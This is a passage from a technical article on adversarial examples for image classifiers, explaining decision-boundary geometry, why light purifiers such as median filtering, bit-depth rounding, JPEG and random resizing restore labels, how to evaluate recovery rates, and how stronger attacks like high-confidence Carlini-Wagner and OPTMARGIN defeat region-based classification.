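These filters also damage the clean image. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a window, so the median filter deletes it and the blur cuts its contrast to a third. This damage raises the size of $e$, which limits how strong a useful filter can be. With an overshoot of 2%, a mild filter with $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.02d$ leaves the picture at $0.94d$, just on the correct side. A stronger one with $a = 0.3$ and $e = 0.3d$ brings it back to $0.61d$. A very strong one with $a = 0.1$ and $e = 1.1d$ leaves it at $1.2d$, so the label stays wrong even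 though the filter removes 90% of the adversarial change. It also makes the classifier mislabel the clean image, since $e$ alone exceeds $d$.

The condition also implies that the same filters do worse against attacks that push inputs further past the decision boundary. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) cites feature-squeezing results from Xu, Evans and Qi in which the filters gave 83% accuracy on Carlini-Wagner examples and 56% on PGD examples, both on CIFAR-10.

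### Random noise leaves the adversarial change in place

Adding noise removes none of the adversarial perturbation, so $a$ is exactly 1 in the recovery condition. Because $e$ is random, the label returns only if the noise happens to push the picture back by more than the overshoot.

Let the example lie a distance $m$ past a flat boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value. The movement along $n$ then also has standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of pixels. The chance that one draw restores the label is

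$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. For any positive $m$ this is below one half. With $m = 0.005$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, it is $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 31%.

The total length of that noise in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$, which is 110 times the distance back to the boundary. Yet more than two thirds of the draws fail to cross the boundary, because the noise is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions and only one of them leads straight across. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.05 increases the chance of crossing to 46%, but the chance never exceeds 50%, however strong the noise. A majority vote over many noisy copies would therefore keep the wrong label.

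Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the same geometry starting from the clean image. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$, its boundary must be about 0.23 from the original, although a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from it. For test images on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they compared the noise level that produced 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images were close to the relationship for a flat boundary, and Ford and colleagues conclude that a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain why adversarial examples exist.

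But a flat boundary can't explain why majority votes often work. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) reports that a vote over 100 noisy copies gave the correct label for 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. With a single flat boundary, the vote would have corrected almost none of them. The correct class must therefore fill more of the space around these examples than the wrong class. Either the boundary bends around the example, or several pieces of boundary enclose it.

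The bend can be very slight. Suppose the boundary curves away from the clean image, and so around the adversarial one, with an average curvature of $1/R$ over all its directions. (A circle of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$, so a large $R$ means a nearly flat surface.) Noise carries the image sideways by about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ in $N$ dimensions, and at that distance the boundary has curved away by about

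$$\frac{\sigma^2 N}{2R}.$$

In the worked example with $R = 30$, this is about 0.005, which cancels the overshoot, so half the draws restore the label. With $R = 10$ it is about 0.015, and 85% of draws succeed, compared with 31% for a flat boundary. A majority vote would then almost always recover the label, even though the boundary's radius of curvature is 18 times the length of the noise. In high dimensions, many tiny sideways movements over a slightly curved surface add up, much as small aligned pixel changes do.

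### The shape of the boundary around an adversarial example

He and colleagues measured this shape by moving away from an image in random directions until the label changed, and recording the distance and the new class. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 perpendicular directions. On MNIST they used 784, the full dimension of the space, and searched each forwards and backwards, for a total of 1,568 searches per image. Their comparison included clean images, FGSM examples and Carlini-Wagner examples with $\kappa = 0$.

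For the Carlini-Wagner examples, most directions led to the original class, and the boundary was so close that, according to He and colleagues, a small step in nearly every direction was enough to cross back. This is direct evidence against a single flat boundary. Moving in opposite directions can't both lead across a flat boundary, so at most half of the 1,568 MNIST searches could have reached one.

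Clean images were farther from the boundary along random directions than adversarial examples were. FGSM examples were more like clean images in this respect than Carlini-Wagner examples were, but random noise still changed their labels more easily than it changed those of clean images. A small check on 450 ImageNet images gave similar results.

He and colleagues measured distances on CIFAR-10 coarsely, testing points 2 brightness levels apart (root-mean-square over the pixels), while the Carlini-Wagner changes averaged only 0.8 levels on the normally trained network. The first test point was therefore more than twice as far from the adversarial example as the clean image was. The search can show which class surrounds the example at that distance, but not how close the nearest boundary is.

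Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature directly in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018). For two networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, they found the boundary point nearest each image and computed how the boundary curves there in every direction. It was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and it tended to bend away from the clean image. A boundary that bends this way curves around the region just behind it, where a minimum-norm attack leaves its example.

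The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues estimated 200 of them from 100 training images and measured what fraction of a given change's length lay within them. For random noise the fraction was 0.25, as expected by chance ($\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.255$). For DeepFool changes it was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other. Noise confined to these directions also caused far more errors than noise that avoided them. Voting can still recover the correct label when so few directions are curved. If the boundary curves in only 200 of the 3,072 directions and is flat in the rest, a radius of about 2 in each of the 200 gives the same average curvature as $R = 30$ in all 3,072.

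An earlier version of the paper, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), also recovers labels from curvature alone. It estimates the curvature around an image by sampling random directions. If the estimate marks the image as perturbed, the method returns the class whose boundary curves around it most strongly. On DeepFool examples for ImageNet, this gave the original label for 92% of the images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. The method became worse at telling perturbed images from clean ones when the changes were multiplied by 2 and by 5, so the useful curvature is local to the region just past the boundary.

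Curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, and Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that earlier estimates contained errors. Their corrected method still supports the main finding. Across 50 test images, they found that at every boundary point the boundary bent towards the clean image in some directions and away from it in others. In normally trained networks, it tended to bend away on average. The boundary was also more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of ordinary test images.

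On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that a noise vote gave the correct label for 79% of Carlini-Wagner examples on an adversarially trained network, close to the network's 86% accuracy on clean images. The vote might be expected to work less well on such a network, because Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter. The flatter boundary may still bend enough for the vote to work, since an average radius of 10 would be enough in the worked example. But nobody has measured curvature and votes on the same networks here, so this explanation is a guess.

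Ford and colleagues' results limit how far the bend can extend. In two-dimensional slices of the image space, their boundaries looked straight over distances of about 2.2 on CIFAR-10. A curve of radius 30 departs from a straight line by only 0.08 over that distance, so the slices don't rule out such a curve. Their comparison of error rates in noise with distances to the boundary is a stricter test. If the same curvature continued in every direction out to 2.2, errors in noise would be much rarer than the formula for a flat boundary predicts, and they saw no such gap for most images. The two sets of results are consistent if the boundary bends mainly near the point closest to the clean image and flattens out farther away.

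Roth and colleagues saw a similar shape around fixed-budget examples. They averaged the probability of the true class over many planes, each containing the adversarial change and one random perpendicular direction. The wrong class occupied a cone around the adversarial direction, with the true class on its sides. Among the classes other than the wrong one, the true class gained probability fastest under small and moderate noise.

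The correct class never became the most probable, however, so noise alone did not generally restore the label. On average, these PGD examples crossed the boundary 43% of the way from the clean image to the adversarial one, an overshoot of about 133%. When an example lies too far past the boundary, even a boundary that curves in the favorable direction doesn't help.

### Persistence under noise

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures how much noise can be added to an image before its label becomes unstable. An image $x$ is $(\gamma, \sigma)$-stable if at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its noisy copies keep its label, where the copies are drawn from a Gaussian with mean $x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value. The $\gamma$-persistence of $x$ is the largest $\sigma^*$ such that $x$ is stable at every noise level below $\sigma^*$. The paper sets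 $\gamma = 0.7$ and finds $\sigma^*$ by bisection, drawing a batch of noisy copies at each level tested. Persistence does not depend on whether the label is correct.

For a flat boundary at distance $m$, a share $\Phi(m/\sigma)$ of the copies keep their label. This share equals 0.7 when $\sigma \approx 1.9m$, so persistence is about 1.9 times the distance on either side of the boundary. Along a straight path from a clean image to an adversarial one, persistence would fall steadily to zero at the boundary and then rise at the same rate.

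Bell and colleagues followed such a path on the ImageNet network VGG-16, from a photograph of a goldfinch to a BIM example that the network labelled an indigo bunting, another bird. Persistence dropped around the boundary, but not symmetrically on the two sides. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the original class.

They also compared average persistence for many goldfinch photographs, with attacks towards 28 other classes. On VGG-16, the average was 0.0146 for the natural images and 0.0011 for the adversarial ones. On AlexNet, an older network, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049. These averages are weaker evidence of a bend in the boundary than the path is, because an example close to a flat boundary would also have low persistence. The VGG-16 averages alone are also consistent with a flat boundary and an overshoot of about 8%.

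On MNIST, Bell and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and attacked them with the method of Szegedy and colleagues:

| MNIST network | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, strong regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Single layer, weak regularisation | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 0.78 | 0.08 |
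| Convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.09 |

For the convolutional networks, adversarial examples lose their label at about a ninth of the noise that natural images withstand. For the single-layer networks, adversarial examples are often more stable than natural digits, because fooling these simple models takes such a large change to the image. The fragility that makes noise useful therefore depends on the network and the attack, and an evaluator can't assume it for an untested classifier.

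### Why the label that returns is usually the correct one

When light purification moves an adversarial example near the boundary out of the wrong class, it usually returns it to the true class, because that class has the second-highest logit by a wide margin. The logits of the true and wrong classes are equal at the boundary, while those of the other classes are usually lower. Suppose that just past the boundary the wrong class has a logit of 3.05, the true class 2.95 and the next-highest class 1.00. The true class needs to gain 0.10 on the wrong class to win. The third class would need to gain 2.05, about twenty times as much, and a light purifier rarely moves the logits that far.

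The classes and images near an adversarial example also help explain why purification can restore the correct label. He et al. measured the share of their random directions that led to the most common neighbouring class. This share was especially high for Carlini-Wagner examples compared with clean images, though the gap was smaller on CIFAR-10. Roth et al. compared an adversarial example's distance to its own clean image with its distance to the nearest other image in the data. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, the ratio averaged 0.075, so the nearest other image was about 13 times as far away. Noise is therefore more likely to bring out features of the original image than features of another.

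Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, build a purifier on the same geometry. It reconstructs the picture in stages, finds points where the classifier's label changes from one stage to the next, and moves a small step from those points, away from the adversarial image. Ding and colleagues warn that just picking a picture near the boundary is unsafe, because it may belong to a wrong class.

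Targeted attacks make it more likely that purification gives a third label, neither the correct one nor the attacker's. Suppose an attack changes a picture of a cat until the model labels it "truck", and along the way the picture passes through the region the model labels "dog". The last boundary it crosses is between dog and truck, so removing a little of the change gives "dog". The purifier has to move the picture back across a second boundary to reach "cat". Counting every example that loses its adversarial label as a recovery would therefore overstate how often purification restores the correct label.

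Too much noise also shifts predictions to other classes. In Bell and colleagues' goldfinch example, the original label returned once the noise was strong enough to overcome "indigo bunting", but it led only over a short range of noise levels before other classes took over. In some of their other examples, the original label never led.

An attacker can also craft examples that drift under noise towards another wrong class instead of the true one. Bell and colleagues describe such an attack from *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). The correct label returns so reliably after an ordinary minimum-norm attack partly because that attack's objective includes nothing to prevent it.

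## Applying a light purifier and counting the recovered labels

A static test measures how often a purifier brings back the correct label when the attack took no account of the purifier. It has five steps:

1. Classify the clean images and keep only those that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Attack the bare classifier on each of these images.
3. Save each result as an 8-bit image in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it, and keep it only if the classifier still mislabels it.
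4. Purify the remaining images and classify them again.
5. Run the clean images from step 1 through the same purifier and classify those too.

The recovery rate is the share of images kept at step 3 that get the correct label at step 4. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* defines the same quantity under the name "destruction rate". With $C(x)$ equal to 1 if the classifier labels $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise, it is

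$$\frac{\sum C(x)\,[1 - C(x')]\,C(P(x'))}{\sum C(x)\,[1 - C(x')]}.$$

Both sums exclude images that the classifier never labelled correctly and images on which the attack failed. If the purifier is random, the evaluator should repeat step 4 several times and average the results.

Step 5 guards against purifiers that ruin the picture. Zuo and Zeng (2020), in *Erase and Restore*, randomly erased 5% to 15% of the pixels in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that their network had labelled correctly. Accuracy on these clean images fell from 100% to between 24% and 36%, so a failed attack would have meant little. When they also filled the gaps by inpainting, which reconstructs missing pixels from their surroundings, clean accuracy was 90.5% to 96.6%. Erasing and inpainting together cut the success rate of Carlini-Wagner examples from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%.

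### What 8-bit saving does on its own

A clean picture comes from an 8-bit file, so its values lie exactly on the 256 levels the file can store. This is the favourable case for rounding, because saving the attacked picture erases every change smaller than half a level, about 0.002.

The problem is worst for large images because a minimum-norm attack can spread its change over more pixels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, report average $L_2$ distortions for a Carlini-Wagner attack of 2.87 on MNIST, 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, these distortions would change each value by about 26, 1.3 and 0.4 levels on the 0–255 scale. The typical change on ImageNet is therefore less than half a level, and it is lost when the image is saved in a file that stores only whole levels.

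Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured the damage by running 20 published attack tools with their default settings and saving the results as integers. Saving lowered the success rate of 14 of them. These are some of the results on 100 ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | Success before saving | Success after saving |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
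| Method of Szegedy and colleagues | 100% | 77% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different networks, so the order of the rows isn't a controlled ranking. In a more controlled comparison, Bu and colleagues ran BIM again using Foolbox, a software library that by default follows the attack with a binary search between the clean image and the adversarial one. The search pulls each example back to the decision boundary, and the share of successes lost when the images were saved rose from 0% to 90%. Part of that rise comes from the fractional pixel values that the binary search produces, not from closeness to the boundary. The original BIM changes pixels by whole levels, so its pixel values don't need rounding when the images are saved. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) also finds that the Carlini-Wagner attack and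 an $L_2$ version of PGD fail on ImageNet with 8-bit rounding but not without it.

An evaluator who skips step 3 will credit the purifier with this effect. In the DeepFool row, for example, if the evaluator attacks in floating point, records 0% accuracy, and then saves, purifies and classifies the examples, a purifier that does nothing will appear to recover 77% of the labels.

An attacker can avoid most of the loss by choosing how to round. Carlini and Wagner's pixel-by-pixel repair is one way, and Bu and colleagues confirm on MNIST that it keeps many more examples adversarial without adding distortion. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as an optimisation problem. In its simplest version, each pixel can be rounded up or down, and the method looks for the combination that is hardest to detect while keeping the image adversarial. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient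 to decide which way to round each pixel. An image that is still adversarial after being saved this way can be very close to the boundary, so a purifier may well undo the attack.

### The feature-squeezing tests

The best-known static tests of light purifiers date from 2017. Xu and colleagues proposed filters called "feature squeezers", mainly as parts of a detector, but first measured how well the filters restored labels. They took the first 100 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacked them in eleven ways without accounting for the filters, and saved the results as 8-bit images. The CIFAR-10 network was a DenseNet, and the ImageNet network was a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones.

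The table shows accuracy on four kinds of adversarial example and on clean images. The Carlini-Wagner column is for an $L_2$ attack that targets the class numbered one higher than the true class.

| Dataset and filter | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 15% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit rounding | 17% | 13% | 40% | 40% | 94.55% |
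| CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding | 21% | 29% | 72% | 84% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 38% | 56% | 83% | 87% | 89.29% |
| ImageNet, none | 1% | 0% | 11% | 10% | 69.70% |
| ImageNet, 5-bit rounding | 2% | 0% | 21% | 68% | 69.40% |
| ImageNet, 4-bit rounding | 5% | 4% | 44% | 84% | 68.00% |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 22% | 28% | 72% | 81% | 65.40% |

On both datasets, the filters work far better against the two minimum-norm attacks than against the two fixed-budget ones. They also reduce accuracy on clean images. Rounding to 4 bits (16 levels) offers the better tradeoff against Carlini-Wagner examples. On CIFAR-10, it gives 84% accuracy on them and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points, while the median filter gives 87% and lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

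The rounding rows also give some evidence about the shape of the boundary. If rounding error acts like random noise, a flat boundary would allow at most half the labels to be recovered, but the 4-bit recovery rates on CIFAR-10 are well above half. A boundary that curves slightly around the adversarial example could explain these rates. With the radius of 30 from the earlier worked example and an adversarial image 0.007 past the boundary, the noise model predicts 39% recovery at 5 bits and 73% at 4 bits, close to DeepFool's actual figures. But two adjustable numbers can easily fit two measurements, so this is only a consistency check.

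### From accuracy to a recovery rate

Accuracy after purification counts every image, including those that the attack failed to change. If all the images that were already correct stay correct, the recovery rate follows from the accuracy before purification, $A_0$, and the accuracy after it, $A_1$:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 85 of the 100 images. The median filter raised the number of correct labels from 15 to 38, so it recovered 23 of the 85, or 27%. The same calculation gives 48 of 92 for BIM (52%), 81 of 98 for DeepFool (83%) and 87 of 100 for Carlini-Wagner. Raw accuracy can badly overstate the filter's effect. On MNIST, accuracy on FGSM examples was 61% with a 2×2 median filter and 54% with no filter, so the recovery rate was only about 15%.

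Assuming that correct images stay correct makes these figures lower bounds. If the filter had caused all 15 images that survived FGSM to be misclassified, then all 38 correct labels would be recoveries, and the rate would be 45%. For DeepFool, the same worst case raises the rate only to 85%, because just two images survived the attack. Anyone with the per-image results can count the recoveries directly.

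With so few images, sampling error matters too. Treating the 100 seeds as a random sample gives 95% intervals of roughly 19% to 37% for FGSM, 42% to 62% for BIM, 74% to 89% for DeepFool and 79% to 92% for Carlini-Wagner. The difference between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner could easily be chance, but the gap between those two and the fixed-budget attacks, FGSM and BIM, is too large to be chance.

Even perfect removal of the attack would not give a 100% recovery rate, because the median filter makes the network mislabel some clean images. The clean accuracies in the table imply that between 89% and 94% of the images the CIFAR-10 network labels correctly are still labeled correctly after filtering, depending on how many wrong labels the filter fixes. A recovery rate of 83% or 87% is therefore not far from the most this filter could achieve.

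### High confidence is not distance from the boundary

Judged by softmax probability, some of the minimum-norm examples in these tests were not borderline cases. The CIFAR-10 network gave the wrong class a mean probability of 97.9% on the Carlini-Wagner examples, whereas the leading class can have at most 50% at a tie. Xu and colleagues had adjusted the attacks to produce confident mistakes, because a defender could otherwise reject the examples for their low confidence alone.

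A probability of 97.9% corresponds to a logit margin of at least $\ln(0.979/0.021) \approx 3.8$. The distance past the boundary depends on how steeply the logits change. Suppose the clean image had a margin of 10 and the margin changes at a constant rate along the attack's path. The margin then shifts by 13.8 over the average distortion of 0.288, and only about 0.08 of that distortion lies beyond the boundary. This overshoot is 38% of the distance to the boundary, or about 28% of the whole change, so a filter that removes slightly more than 28% of the change can restore the label, provided it does little else to the image.

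The median filter restored far fewer FGSM examples than Carlini-Wagner examples, even though the FGSM examples had lower mean confidence (84.9% against 97.9% on CIFAR-10, and 64.0% against 76.3% on ImageNet). Anyone who ranked the attacks by confidence would have predicted the opposite. Bisection along the line from the adversarial example to the clean image is a better check of how close the example is to the boundary.

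In a separate note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, the same researchers (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) applied the 2×2 median filter to attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks used the code's default parameters, except for a lower iteration limit. Accuracy on untargeted $L_2$ examples rose from 0% to 90.4% on MNIST and to 68.2% on CIFAR-10. They remark that the attacks are considered effective because they change the input so little, and that this is partly why such a simple filter works against them.

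The CIFAR-10 figure looks low mainly because the denominator includes images that the network got wrong even before the attack. The network labelled only 78.3% of the clean images correctly, and 73.0% after filtering. Among the images it originally labelled correctly, the recovery rate is at most 87%, which assumes that every restored label belongs to one of those images.

The note also shows why an evaluator should count third labels separately. After filtering, 67.2% of the images from the targeted $L_2$ attack on CIFAR-10 got the correct label, 3.3% got the attacker's label, and 29.5% got a third label, although many of that last group would have been misclassified without any attack. An evaluator who counted only the attacker's label would conclude that the filter had defeated the attack almost completely.

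### What else differs between the attacks

The columns of the table differ in more than overshoot. DeepFool and this Carlini-Wagner attack minimise $L_2$ distortion, while FGSM and BIM work within an $L_\infty$ limit. Only the Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted. The average $L_2$ distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.24 for DeepFool, 0.29 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.37 for BIM and 0.86 for FGSM, so the attacks that were easier to undo also changed the images less on average.

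Xu and colleagues also ran the $L_\infty$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which helps to separate these explanations. This attack shrinks the largest change to any pixel until it can't succeed with less. On CIFAR-10, with the same choice of target, its examples were more distorted than BIM's in both $L_\infty$ (0.012 against 0.008) and $L_2$ (0.45 against 0.37). Yet the median filter gave 84% accuracy on them and only 56% on BIM's. Neither the norm nor the size of the change can explain this difference, but a smaller overshoot can, because a targeted attack may have to travel further to reach its boundary and still stop soon after crossing it. However, Xu and colleagues didn't measure overshoot, and the two attacks may also produce patterns that a median filter treats differently.

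The pattern of the change matters in other cases. The $L_0$ version of the attack alters about 2% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, some of them by more than half the brightness range. Rounding to 4 bits restores only 7% of these labels because it can't reverse such large changes. The median filter restores 88% because it removes isolated odd pixels.

The usual ranking of the attacks does not hold on MNIST. Rounding every pixel to black or white recovers about 86% of BIM examples and 83% of Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ examples. BIM could change each pixel by at most about 0.3, so it could not push a pure black or white pixel past the midpoint of 0.5. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit, and its largest pixel change per image averaged 0.66. A high recovery rate on MNIST may therefore reflect how black and white the digits are rather than how near the examples lie to the boundary.

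### JPEG compression at three sizes of attack

Varying the strength of a single attack isolates the effect of size more cleanly. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) does this with FGSM on the ImageNet validation set, using the OverFeat network and JPEG at quality 75. FGSM takes a single step, so its change at 5 brightness levels has the same pattern as its change at 1 level and is exactly five times as large.

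| FGSM budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The last column is the accuracy gained from JPEG divided by the accuracy lost to the attack, measured from 58% on the clean images. This only approximates the recovery rate, because the test included images that the network mislabelled before the attack.

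Recovery falls steadily as the attack grows, even with the same norm, pattern and purifier. A larger change usually overshoots the boundary by more, but it also pushes more of JPEG's coefficients across a rounding threshold, so a larger share of it survives. At still larger budgets, even harsh compression does little. Xu and colleagues cite a test from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* in which JPEG at quality 10 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a budget of 16 levels.

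Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether other disturbances of the same size would work as well as JPEG. For each attacked image, they took the pixel changes JPEG had made, shuffled them to random positions, and added them back to the attacked image, which kept the distribution of changes exactly the same. At the smallest budget, accuracy was 23% with no processing, 48% with real JPEG, and 7% with the shuffled changes. JPEG's benefit therefore depended on where it changed the pixels, as one would expect if it removes part of the attack rather than just moving images back across the boundary. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares JPEG with a later compression format and attributes the gain from both mainly to their suppression of high-frequency content, the finest detail in an image.

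### Random resizing

The highest static recovery rates come from a purifier that seems to do very little. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarge a 299-pixel-square picture to a random size of at most 330 pixels and place it at a random position in a 331-pixel black frame. They tested 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks had classified correctly, and averaged the results over three random runs. On the Inception-v3 network, accuracy rose from 0% to 98.3% for DeepFool examples and from 0% to 96.9% for Carlini-Wagner examples. Accuracy on clean images put through the same process was 97.3%, so the purifier removed almost all of each attack's effect on accuracy. Results on the other three networks were similar.

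FGSM was again much harder to undo. Purification raised accuracy on Inception-v3 from 33.2% to 65.1% at a budget of 2 levels, and from 33.0% to 52.4% at 10 levels. By the recovery formula, these are recovery rates of about 48% and 29%.

Xie and colleagues also tried an even simpler alteration, changing the brightness of the whole picture by a random amount. This alone gave 79.4% accuracy on DeepFool examples and 34.5% on Carlini-Wagner ones. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the attacker's change in place, except where values reach black or white, so its removal can't easily explain the success against DeepFool. That success suggests that the correct class occupies most of the space around those examples, as He and colleagues found with random directions. The networks were also trained with random brightness changes, which may have helped.

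Xie and colleagues attribute their results to the number of steps in the attack. They argue that iterative attacks overfit the exact network and input size they were computed for, while single-step attacks such as FGSM transfer better to a resized picture. Their experiments can't separate this explanation from distance to the boundary, because both of their iterative attacks were minimum-norm attacks and their only fixed-budget attack had a single step. BIM, which they didn't test, has many steps and a fixed budget. In the feature-squeezing tests on ImageNet, the 2×2 median filter gave 28% accuracy on BIM examples, close to the 22% on FGSM examples and far below the 72% on DeepFool examples. Those tests used a different purifier and network, but the result favours distance over the number of steps as the explanation.

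## Repeating the test with examples placed further past the boundary

The static tests compared attacks that differ in norm, target and pattern as well as in overshoot. An evaluator can mostly isolate the effect of overshoot by keeping the attack and the purifier the same and placing the examples deeper inside the wrong class on each run. If the purifier restored labels mainly because the examples were close to the boundary, the recovery rate should fall quickly as the depth increases.

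### Ways to add room

The obvious method is to raise the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter κ, the logit margin required for the wrong class. For a linear classifier, the overshoot is κ divided by the clean image's margin. In the earlier linear example, where the clean margin is 5, κ = 1 gives an overshoot of 20% and κ = 5 gives 100%. The attack searches again for each κ, so it can find a new direction in which a small perturbation reaches the larger margin.

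Lengthening a change that an attack has already found is quicker. If $\delta$ is that change, the new example is $x + (1+\alpha)\delta$, with pixel values clipped to the valid range. Apart from clipping, this raises the distortion by exactly the fraction $\alpha$. It needs no gradients and works with any attack. DeepFool's final step already does this with $\alpha = 0.02$. However, the direction of $\delta$ is selected for reaching the boundary quickly, and it may not lead far into the wrong class.

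A fixed-budget attack such as PGD also places examples further past the boundary, but it uses the same budget on every image, including those that start very close to the boundary. When He and colleagues ran FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness levels, the average distortion was 8.00 levels, compared with 0.82 for Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0. Both figures are root-mean-square (RMS) distortions, which are the $L_2$ distortion divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

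Finally, the attacker can look for an example that the classifier mislabels along with many points around it. This requires a rough idea of how far the purifier moves an image. The other methods require no knowledge of the purifier, unless the attacker tries several values of κ or α and keeps the smallest one whose example is still misclassified after purification. That search uses the purifier's output labels but not its gradients.

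### Region classification

Researchers have tried most of these methods on one defence, region classification, which Cao and Gong (2017) proposed in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. The defence changes every pixel value in an image by a random amount of at most $r$, classifies the result, repeats this 1,000 times and returns the most common label.

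Cao chooses $r$ by raising it in steps of 0.01 for as long as the vote is at least as accurate as the bare classifier on clean validation images. This gave $r = 0.3$ on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

Cao then attacked 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. The Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack with κ = 0 succeeded every time against the classifiers without the vote, but with the vote it succeeded 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

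These targeted rates make the defence look stronger than it is, because a vote for a third label counts as a failed attack. The untargeted attack succeeds if any of an image's nine examples gets a wrong label. It succeeded against the vote on 19% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images. The vote gave the attacker's label to only about 2 of the 900 targeted MNIST examples, so most of the 19 untargeted successes there must have been votes for a third label.

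Examples that minimise the $L_0$ norm survived more often. The untargeted $L_0$ attack succeeded against the vote on 95% of MNIST images and 41% of CIFAR-10 images. Cao suggests that these examples lie further past the boundary, which can happen when an attack minimises the $L_0$ norm.

Lengthening the changes raised the success rates, but not to 100%. On MNIST the best targeted result was 64%, with the $L_2$ change doubled (He and colleagues cite 63% from the earlier conference version). Half the attacks succeeded with only 25% more distortion. On CIFAR-10 the best result was 85%, from an $L_\infty$ change made 2.8 times as long. Beyond these lengths the success rate fell, which Cao attributes to images passing through the target class into another one. Those images would still count as successes for an untargeted attack.

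Raising κ worked better. With κ around 20, every targeted example on MNIST defeated the vote, with 70% more distortion on average than at κ = 0. Doubling the length of the change adds more distortion than that and succeeds less often, so it is better to let the attack search for a new direction. On CIFAR-10, reaching 100% success took about twice the distortion.

The κ needed varies from image to image, so Cao also tried values up to 40 and kept, for each image and target, the example with the least distortion that still beat the vote. This attack always succeeded. Its average $L_2$ distortion was 2.65 on MNIST and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.01 and 0.18 against the undefended classifier. On MNIST, where the defence had seemed to stop almost every attack, it only raised the distortion needed by about a third. That is a real gain with no loss of clean accuracy, but it is much smaller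 than the static test suggests.

### OPTMARGIN

He and colleagues designed an attack, OPTMARGIN, specifically to beat region classification with little distortion. It can't follow gradients through the vote itself, because a majority vote is not differentiable, so it uses a small differentiable substitute:

1. Choose 19 random offsets $v_1, \dots, v_{19}$, all perpendicular to each other and of the same length. Their RMS size is 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Set $v_{20} = 0$.
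2. Treat the classifier at $x' + v_i$ as a separate classifier for each $i$. This gives 20 copies, one of which sees the adversarial image itself.
3. Give each copy the untargeted Carlini-Wagner loss, with true class $y$:

$$\ell_i(x') = \max\left(f_y(x'+v_i) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x'+v_i),\ -\kappa\right), \qquad \kappa = 0.$$

4. Add up the losses and minimise

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,(\ell_1(x') + \dots + \ell_{20}(x')),$$

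with a binary search over $c$ as in the original attack.

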